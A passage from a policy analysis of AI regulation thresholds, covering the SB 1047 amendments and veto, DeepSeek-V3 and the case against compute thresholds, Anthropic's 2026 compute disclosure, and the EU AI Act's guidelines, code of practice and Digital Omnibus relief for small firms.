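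Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under the law, much as export controls on 1990s supercomputers would apply to today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a threshold based only on compute, but not against SB 1047, because falling prices would also take models below its $100 million cost threshold. To show how quickly coverage would grow, the firm cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that figure was for the compute spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and none of the three qualified.

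The firm had found a real gap in the bill's treatment of fine-tuning. Wiener's $100 million condition did not apply to fine-tuning, and the July text set no minimum cost for it. The gap was small at 2024 prices, when 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, but it would have widened as prices fell. The letter overstated the bill's reach when it added that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill put its main duties on developers, and a company that fine-tuned below the threshold did not count as a developer.

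Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about legal costs, since a young laboratory that crossed the threshold would have to hire outside lawyers. The firm also warned that startups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down.

### The August amendments

Anthropic (2024), which expected the bill to cover its models, offered in a letter of 23 July to support it if legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and penalized companies mostly for causing catastrophes rather than for having inadequate plans. It suggested treating a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It also wanted the state to be able to raise the thresholds but not lower them.

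Wiener accepted many of these ideas in amendments of 15 August, which the bill's sponsors describe in Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main changes were:

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| False statements | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
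| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", as in ordinary negligence law |
| Fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |

The $10 million minimum addressed Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about fine-tuning. It would have made no difference at first, because a fine-tuning run large enough to meet the bill's compute threshold already cost more than that. By the price trend above, it would have started to exempt companies soon after 2026. No agency could have changed the minimum. Anthropic's formula would have set a higher one for expensive models. A company that fine-tuned a $500 million model would have become its developer only after spending $50 million.

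Other changes helped wealthy companies more than small ones. Limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, for example, did nothing for startups the bill had never covered. Consultation could also make the bill stricter. An early version exempted developers from most duties if they certified before training that a model would have no dangerous abilities. The Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could test a model that did not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and deleted the exemption in June. SB 1047 therefore had no equivalent of the EU's procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless.

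Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It thought that compliance was feasible for companies like itself and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required and had applied it to two major releases, so its view is useful evidence on cost, but weaker evidence about a newer laboratory starting from nothing. Several members of Congress remained opposed. They acknowledged the added flexibility in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

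### Newsom's veto

The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, without considering whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. Unlike the startup campaign, he did not argue that the bill would burden startups.

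The four invented developers below show how far apart the two complaints were. Costs again use 2024 prices.

| Developer | Computing cost | Duties under the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Firm of 12 that fine-tunes a covered model for customer service | $50,000 | None |
| Startup that trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 operations | $3.5 million | None |
| Laboratory of 30 that trains a biological model with 10^24 operations | $700,000 | None |
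| New laboratory of 60 that trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations | $140 million | All |

The startups' complaint has some force for the laboratory with the $140 million model, which is young, has a small staff and would have been subject to every duty in the bill. A legislator could have addressed Newsom's complaint, which concerns the biological laboratory, by adding a lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's order did, or by basing duties on tests of what each model could do. Either change would have put duties on small developers, whom Y Combinator said it wanted to protect.

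The bill's original capability test would have addressed part of Newsom's concern. It covered efficient general-purpose models that matched the ability expected from 10^26 operations, though it would probably have missed specialised ones. Wiener dropped the test in the same amendments that added the cost test to help startups, so a concession to small companies had widened the gap that Newsom criticised.

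The compute figures for Anthropic's 2026 models support the prediction behind the veto, but it is less convincing as a reason for the veto. Large models can be dangerous even if small ones are too, and without the bill California had no such rules for either. A partial law could do harm if it led people to relax other precautions or made a better law harder to pass, but Newsom gave no evidence that this would happen. He promised further work, and West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that academics including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li would lead an analysis of frontier models.

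Newsom's objection about basic functions applies to almost any rule on models, because developers must test a model before they know how customers will use it. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that regulating use instead would fail because nobody can enforce the rules on every user. This argument is persuasive for deliberate attacks, since a terrorist won't report a high-risk use to the authorities. It is much less persuasive for hiring or lending, where the user is an identifiable business that a regulator can inspect.

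The factors Newsom wanted the bill to consider, such as critical decisions and sensitive data, are close to those in Colorado's law. A bill based on them would have directed attention to harmful uses of cheap models, but it would also have covered far more small businesses. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers, whereas Colorado's law covered any landlord or employer who bought software for making critical decisions, so it needed an exemption for small ones.

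## From January 2025: capable models trained cheaply, and the case against compute thresholds

In December 2024, three months after Governor Newsom warned that small models might prove as dangerous as large ones, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. The model came close to the best American ones on common tests, though its training used only a third of the compute set as the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek added R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem step by step before answering. The models became a well-known counterexample that defenders of compute thresholds had to address.

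### The argument before DeepSeek

Earlier in 2024, Heim and Koessler had defended compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure, known before training and tied to cost, so a compute threshold spares small companies. They also thought such a threshold would be hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute usually makes its model worse.

A small developer benefits from the early estimate nearly as much as from the exemption. It can multiply its planned parameters by its training tokens and learn within a minute that the law does not apply, without hiring a lawyer or running a test.

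Heim and Koessler thought a law could require precautions for models above the compute threshold, in addition to notification and testing, as long as developers could drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed number to work. Small models were often beating much larger ones that were a year or two older. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) quote Hooker's complaint that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to the measured training compute.

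Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had found real difficulties but had overlooked that a threshold is meant as a first filter, which only has to pick out models worth examining. They accepted that better algorithms would weaken the filter, but thought this might happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold.

The value of a compute threshold therefore depended largely on how fast capable models were getting cheaper to train, and for which companies. If companies below the threshold can only match what the leaders did a year or two earlier, regulators have already seen those capabilities in larger models and can lower the threshold if they need to. But if a company below the threshold can build one of the best models in the world, a dangerous new capability may appear first in a model that no regulator is examining.

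Some of Heim and Koessler's own figures supported Hooker's argument. They cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. Adding that 1 percent to the count, as the EU does, would reflect almost none of the gain.

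### DeepSeek-V3

According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters instead of only the active ones would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the European threshold, so the same model could fall on either side if a law did not specify which parameters to count.

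The table sets V3 beside Epoch AI's estimates for four other models of the period.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips and training time |

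The figures for Claude and GPT-4o are rough because Epoch AI inferred them from how well the models did on tests. The comparison with Llama is firmer. In DeepSeek's results, V3 beat Llama on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million in rented chips. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also had 2,048 advanced chips for the run. A startup with only $6 million could not have done the same, because without the earlier research it would not have known which run to do. V3 therefore weakens two parts of the case for compute thresholds. A model near the frontier can fall below the threshold, and the cost of its final training run can be a poor guide to what the developer can afford.

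However, V3 was only roughly level with models that American companies had released about half a year earlier, so it is better evidence for lowering the compute threshold than for abandoning compute thresholds altogether.

### Why the count reveals less than it did

Better algorithms are the most general reason. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability. They found that the compute needed to reach the same score fell sixfold each year. They could measure this because they built the scale without assuming that ability rises with compute.

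Estimates of this rate vary widely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower one, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. EU negotiators chose their threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. At the sixfold rate, training an equally capable model would take about 5 × 10^22 operations in December 2026, which is below even the Commission's 10^23 starting point for a general-purpose model. At the slower rate, it would take 2 × 10^24. The sixfold rate may not hold for such small models, but at either rate a model with the abilities that worried the negotiators in 2023 now falls below their threshold.

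Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but that it was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A compute threshold puts the most scrutiny on the developers that use the most computation, even if they use it inefficiently.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from someone else's training run, because a large model's answers are much more useful to learn from than ordinary web pages. Suppose a "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a "student" model with 30 billion parameters trains on 5 trillion tokens that include them. The teacher uses two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 8 × 10^23 operations in all. Training the student takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is 1.7 × 10^24,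 about a sixth of the European threshold, even if training the teacher took 4 × 10^25.

Reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's ability after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, gives figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026. A lower pretraining loss means the model predicts text better. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

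| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but o1's later training made it far more capable. GPT-4.5 had better pre-training than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but it scored lower than o1 and o3. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration began roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

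Reinforcement learning uses computation too, so a law that counts every stage of training will include it. But no law's training count includes the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model can use more computation at that stage by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation on each answer can usually make up for using about 100 times less in training, within limits.

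One person with one hard problem can afford this, though it would be expensive for a company with millions of users. V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. One A100 chip at full speed could perform a thousand times as many in about four minutes. A compute threshold is therefore a weaker safeguard against misuse by a few determined people than against faults in a widely used product.

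### Changing what the law counts

Laws could try to count more of this. Epoch AI notes that regulators often leave distillation, artificial training data and reasoning training out of their calculations. Pistillo and Villalobos examine Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, and propose a correction for each technique:

| Technique | Gap in the legal definition | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
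| Fine-tuning | The US order did not make clear whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training |
| Distillation and other reuse of a model | Neither law makes clear whether the earlier model counts | Allow for a saving of up to about ten times |
| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | Neither law covers it when both versions are below the line | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
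| More computation per answer | Neither law counts it | Take it into account, with the training it replaces |

The 15 percent figure comes from their finding that fine-tuning measurably improves general performance, by about 2 percent, once it uses 14.4 percent as much compute as the original training.

The correction for distillation would affect small developers most. If a regulator multiplied the hypothetical student's 1.7 × 10^24 operations by ten, the model would be above the European threshold, although its computing would have cost about $1.2 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Its developer would have to evaluate it for systemic risks and report incidents, like a company that had paid for a run ten times as large. Some distilled models would warrant these obligations, but ten times is the top of the range, so a flat multiplier would also impose them on models that gained little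 from their teachers. A small developer that buys the teacher's answers from another company may not know how large the teacher is.

The computation used for each answer would be even harder to include. Before release, a developer can only guess how much its customers will use, and it has no control over people who download the weights. If this computation counted, a company could no longer work out its total before training, which was the main attraction of a compute threshold for small firms.

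### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and the most recent are from mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached that level. Pistillo and Villalobos had found around 20 models above the threshold in Epoch AI's data as of the end of 2024. The 33 include models from Mistral and from Inflection AI, a young American company, so the European threshold was already covering startups. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative.

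Most of these estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI rates only nine as high-precision. For many of the rest, it inferred the compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is most likely to overstate compute for efficient developers. For DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, the estimate was 4.6 times too high because the model was unusually efficient for its size.

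Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the numbers to 2030. The researchers first forecast each year's largest training run from spending on chips, the performance a dollar buys and how long training lasts. They then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many models were likely to be close to the largest. They drew random samples from this distribution and counted how many models exceeded each threshold.

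| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

They count only notable models, such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones, and treat versions built on the same training run, like DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one model. A law that counted each released version would cover more. The count is least complete for small models. In 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable.

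*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Even the low figure is about three times the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. All these forecasts assume that developers keep making their training runs larger.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

That assumption has looked less reliable since 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many had used far fewer. Kaplan thought a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Compute remained perhaps the most important resource for that research, but much of it went into experiments, artificial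 data and reinforcement learning.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the low figures include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. A missing category of computation therefore does not seem to explain why the figures are low.

There was a sign of this in early 2025, when Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). The company expected future models to be much bigger. Later models became much more capable, but most of those released in 2026 were still trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

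The disclosure is a serious problem for the American threshold. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the legal definitions quoted by the California Department of Technology. Anthropic may well have done so. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold, and the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with that. But a competitor could build excellent models, keep every run at 8 × 10^25 and never come under the law. Efficient training also saves money, so a company could do this without trying to avoid regulation.

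The disclosure is weaker evidence against the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, or with 2 × 10^25, would be above that threshold, and the disclosure does not establish that any frontier model fell below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has itself called for governments to apply a threshold of 10^25 to large developers. This would cover more of its own models, but also competitors with fewer resources for compliance.

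How long the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations remains useful depends on whether legislators want it to cover the leading developers or every model with a given ability. If compute needs fall sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 will take 10^25 about 15 months later, in early 2028. Leading developers will probably use such savings to build better models instead of smaller ones, so they may stay above the threshold for longer. Companies a year or two behind them will be able to reproduce today's best models with less compute than the threshold.

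### Testing models instead

The obvious alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Developers can make a model look worse on tests, but only within commercial limits. Kaplan points out, in 机器之心's account, that a developer who lowers a broad capability score must either make the product worse or lie about it, while a worse pretraining loss does almost no commercial harm because customers never see it. Loss would also have been a bad basis for a threshold in practice, since a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

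The cost to a small developer depends on which tests the law requires. Standard question sets need little computing. A model with 37 billion active parameters would use about 7.4 × 10^18 operations to write 100 million tokens of answers, which would take less than seven hours on one A100 at full speed. Tests for dangerous abilities need specialists, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. Three specialists working for three months at $200,000 a year each would cost $150,000. That would be about 4 percent of the computing cost for the startup with a $3.5 million training run, but three times the computing cost for the firm that fine-tuned a model for $50,000.

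A test-based threshold makes developers pay for testing before they know whether the law covers them, and most would find it does not. Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter because they are hard to carry out and come too late to affect training. Both problems would be smaller if every developer ran the cheap question sets and only those with high scores went on to expert testing. A regulator could also test the leading models itself, at little cost to the developers. Under either arrangement, the law could not require a company to secure a model before its first tests.

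### Combining compute with other measures

Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to cover the most capable models, or user numbers to cover the most widely used. Another option is to combine compute with revenue or spending. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed figures of 10^25 operations, $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending, according to 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026). SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and has trained a model above 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

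If a rule covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, a small developer can confirm that it is exempt by checking its own accounts. Legislators can also set a low compute threshold without covering startups. The rule resembles company-based regulation, with the compute test added to exclude firms that spend heavily on other kinds of AI. However, it would miss a company like DeepSeek in 2024. V3 was trained with less than 10^25 operations, and even if it had used more, a developer with modest spending would have been exempt.

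Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If methods improve sixfold in a year, 10^25 operations at the end of the year count as 6 × 10^25 at the beginning. Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk but much harder to measure, because each developer has its own methods and keeps them secret. A regulator that used an industry average would overstate the ability of a startup with ordinary methods and understate that of a company like DeepSeek. The startup could correct the error only by paying for tests.

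### A threshold that moves

Some of these problems arise because legislators write a fixed number into law and don't update it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, although Reason Foundation doubts that an annual review can keep up.

A formula could update the threshold automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 new models would be above that threshold in 2030, compared with 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations by then. Small developers would almost always be exempt. But the threshold would depend on the most compute anyone had used rather than on how capable the models were. After Grok-3 it would have been 4.6 × 10^25, above Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single run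 of 10^27 operations would have raised it to 10^26 and exempted most of the Claude models of 2026. Companies also rarely publish how much compute they use, so a regulator would have to collect the figures, announce the threshold each year and promise not to change it for runs already under way.

A threshold could instead fall as algorithms improve, to keep covering the same level of ability. The table starts at 10^26 operations in 2027 and divides the threshold by six each year. The costs again start from Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024, with the cost of a given amount of compute halving every two years.

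| Start of year | Threshold (FLOP) | Computing cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $25 million |
| 2028 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $2.9 million |
| 2029 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $340,000 |

Within two years, this threshold would cover companies that could not afford a compliance department. It would still measure the same ability, but many more developers would have it. Legislators must therefore eventually choose between monitoring a dangerous ability and exempting small firms.

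It may be reasonable in some cases to stop requiring tests. Heim and Koessler note that the right threshold also depends on how well society can deal with attacks and failures. For example, a regulator has less reason to make a startup test for a model's ability to find software flaws once software makers have fixed the flaws that such models can find. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, so a regulator might raise the threshold for hacking but keep the one for biology low. The few small laboratories that build biological models would then bear most of the cost.

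## 2025 and 2026: Brussels writes the details, widens relief and debates a higher line

The AI Act left open how large a model must be to count as general-purpose and how much fine-tuning makes a company responsible for someone else's model. Both questions mattered a good deal to small developers. The European Commission answered them in guidelines published in July 2025, about two weeks before the rules for models began to apply. A code of practice came out the same month. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council extended relief from the high-risk rules to more companies, but they did not change the threshold of 10^25 operations, which France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise.

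### Which models count as general-purpose

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's consultation draft that April had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission says 10^23 operations is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. By the 6 × N × D formula, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.

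The change helped universities and startups that train small models. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations to train, which would have cost about $60,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The draft would normally have put its developer under the Act's basic duties, and legal advice could easily have cost as much as the computing. The final guidelines normally leave such a developer outside those duties.

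The line is only a guide. A model above it falls outside the category if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and a model below it can be included if it performs many different tasks well. A developer near the line therefore has to judge how general its model is. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will follow them in its enforcement.

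The Commission also treats a company that only uses its model internally as a provider if that use is essential to a product or service the company offers to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A small insurer that trained its own language model to assess claims might count as a provider.

The Commission took comments on the draft for a month. It also drew on work by outside experts, whom its scientific service had brought together in September 2024. The Joint Research Centre (2025) lists six reports from this group, including one on compute thresholds.

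### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

Suppose a startup fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. The startup becomes a provider once it uses more than a third of the original training compute:

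3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

To use that much, it would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The table compares four possible projects, with computing costs at 2024 prices. The last column applies the consultation draft's rule, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a threshold of a third of 10^25 for any model with systemic risk.

| New training data | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of original | Computing cost | Provider under the final rule | Provider under the draft |
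|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.0003% | $85 | No | No |
| 500 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3% | $850,000 | No | No |
| 2 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | $3.4 million | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | $10 million | Yes | Yes |

A startup that adapts a model for customer service probably falls in the first row. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that even under the draft's lower threshold, nobody had yet modified a model enough to become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

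A company that does cross the line has to document only its own changes and the new training data. However, the startup in the last row would have a model built with more than 5 × 10^25 operations, so it should also expect the upper tier's duties, such as evaluation and incident reporting. Pinsent Masons read the draft the same way.

Because the final rule depends on the size of the original model, it most benefits companies that can afford to modify the largest ones. Under the guidelines, a company could use 1.5 × 10^26 operations, fifteen times the systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model the size of Grok-3 before it became a provider. A startup that modified a small open model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations would become a provider after using 10^23, which cost about $70,000 in 2024.

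The one-third share is also more than double the 15 percent at which Pistillo and Villalobos proposed to start counting fine-tuning. Most fine-tuning stays far below both figures, so the original developer is usually still the only company with duties for the model, though it may not know about the change.

### The code of practice

Developers can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the rules for models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. About 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers, rights holders and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and spring 2025.

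Companies that develop general-purpose models attended separate workshops with the experts, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this arrangement as a privilege for big technology companies. The workshops had a practical justification, because developers know which tests they can run and what the tests cost. But a company still planning its first large model probably had less chance to explain what it could afford.

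The most disputed change came in the third draft, in March 2025, which moved several risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, from the list that developers of the most capable models must assess to a list they need only consider. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner for technology. They cited court rulings that only the legislature may decide the essential rules of a law. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

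A shorter list of mandatory risks saves small developers money, since each risk may need its own specialists. It also leaves more to the developer's judgement, which is what concerned the legislators.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model developers. The European Commission describes the third chapter, on safety and security, as relevant only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, which should save a small team from designing its own.

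Under the safety chapter, SMEs and small mid-caps (somewhat larger companies) may be exempt from some reporting commitments and can ask the AI Office for help with evaluations. They must still assess and reduce the same risks as a large company. These terms could help the laboratory of 60 people with a model above 10^25 operations, but not the much larger number of small developers below the threshold, who don't need the chapter.

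The Commission also gave signatories until August 2026 to adapt. Until then, the AI Office would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment in the code as acting in good faith. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two startups at the centre of the 2023 dispute, signed the code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

### Relief for companies that outgrow the SME definition

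In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Beforehand, three consultations on digital policy drew 718 responses, a later call for evidence drew 513, and 106 small firms answered a separate questionnaire. The Commission estimated that the amendments would save businesses, administrations and the public €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no meaningful options to compare.

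The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds small mid-caps to the Act. A Commission recommendation of May 2025 defines these as companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees, and either turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million.

The legislators wanted to spare companies from having to meet all the rules for large enterprises as soon as they stop being SMEs. They argued that small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork. The KIBV (2026), Germany's AI industry association, supported the change because these companies still struggle to raise capital and comply with the law.

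The table compares the relief from the high-risk rules before and after the amendments.

| Relief | Who had it in 2024 | Who has it since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Quality management in proportion to size | All providers | All providers; the text now names SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises with no partner or linked companies | SMEs with no partner or linked companies |
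| Lower cap on fines for most breaches | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Priority access to sandboxes | SMEs, in national sandboxes | Also SMEs and small mid-caps, in any sandbox the AI Office sets up |

The amendment on proportionate quality management changes little, because the 2024 text already applied to companies of every size. The simplified system could matter much more, because quality management was the largest cost in the 2021 study and the system is now open to, for example, a company with 100 employees. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the aim as making compliance easier for more innovators.

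The law does not specify which parts of the system a company may simplify, so the savings depend on guidelines that the Commission has yet to write. The condition about related companies from the Council's 2022 exemption still applies. Small mid-caps cannot use the simplified system.

The clearest benefit for a growing company is the lower cap on fines. Suppose a company that sells recruitment software has €50 million in turnover and hires its 250th employee. Under the 2024 rules, it would have stopped being an SME, and its maximum fine for most breaches would have risen from €1.5 million to €15 million. The maximum now stays at €1.5 million. The jump comes later and is smaller, from €4.5 million to €15 million for a company that outgrows the small mid-cap category at €150 million in turnover. For banned practices, such as manipulative AI systems, small mid-caps can still receive the higher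 fines that apply to large companies.

This should weaken, but not eliminate, the incentive to stop growing that economists found among French firms with 49 employees, since a company with 749 employees still has something to lose by hiring another. Legislators could have avoided the jump in fines by applying the 3 percent limit to all companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the point at which 3 percent equals €15 million.

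### Objections to the omnibus

Civil society groups mostly objected to the omnibus as a whole. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the proposals amounted to deregulation for the sake of speed and would harm consumers. Norwood gave the examples of someone refused a loan because of a biased model and someone charged more for insurance because of a prediction about their health, neither of whom would know why.

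These objections apply more to the postponement of the high-risk duties than to the relief for small mid-caps. A lender that uses a simplified form must still meet the same data and testing requirements, so the form doesn't allow it to use a biased model. The postponement gives lenders of every size until December 2027 to meet those requirements, 16 months later than planned.

A fair objection to the relief is that a company with 700 employees can usually afford a compliance officer, and its software may assess as many people as a larger competitor's. Simpler documentation could also make it harder for an inspector to find a fault. The Commission had no impact assessment to answer these concerns, and it chose the 750-employee limit for companies in general, without considering the particular risks of AI.

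Overlapping laws may be a bigger problem for these companies than size. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* and found that they had more trouble with other laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, than with the AI Act itself. Small firms often could not tell which rules applied to their product. The omnibus addresses part of this by moving most of the AI rules for machinery into machinery law and letting the Commission limit AI Act duties where another product law already gives equal protection.

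Governments and the Parliament also removed some of the Commission's more generous ideas, including its plan to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether technical standards were ready. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark also supported them. Fixed dates help small firms plan, although a firm may have to comply before all the standards are available.

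The Commission also proposed shifting the duty to teach staff about AI from companies to governments. The final law keeps a weaker duty for companies of every size, which must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

The amendments also add fines that may help small firms that build high-risk products on someone else's model. The Act requires these firms to have a written agreement with the model's developer about the information and technical help they need, and the fines are for breaking this rule. The rule covers general-purpose models even if they are open, though it is unclear how a developer would make an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

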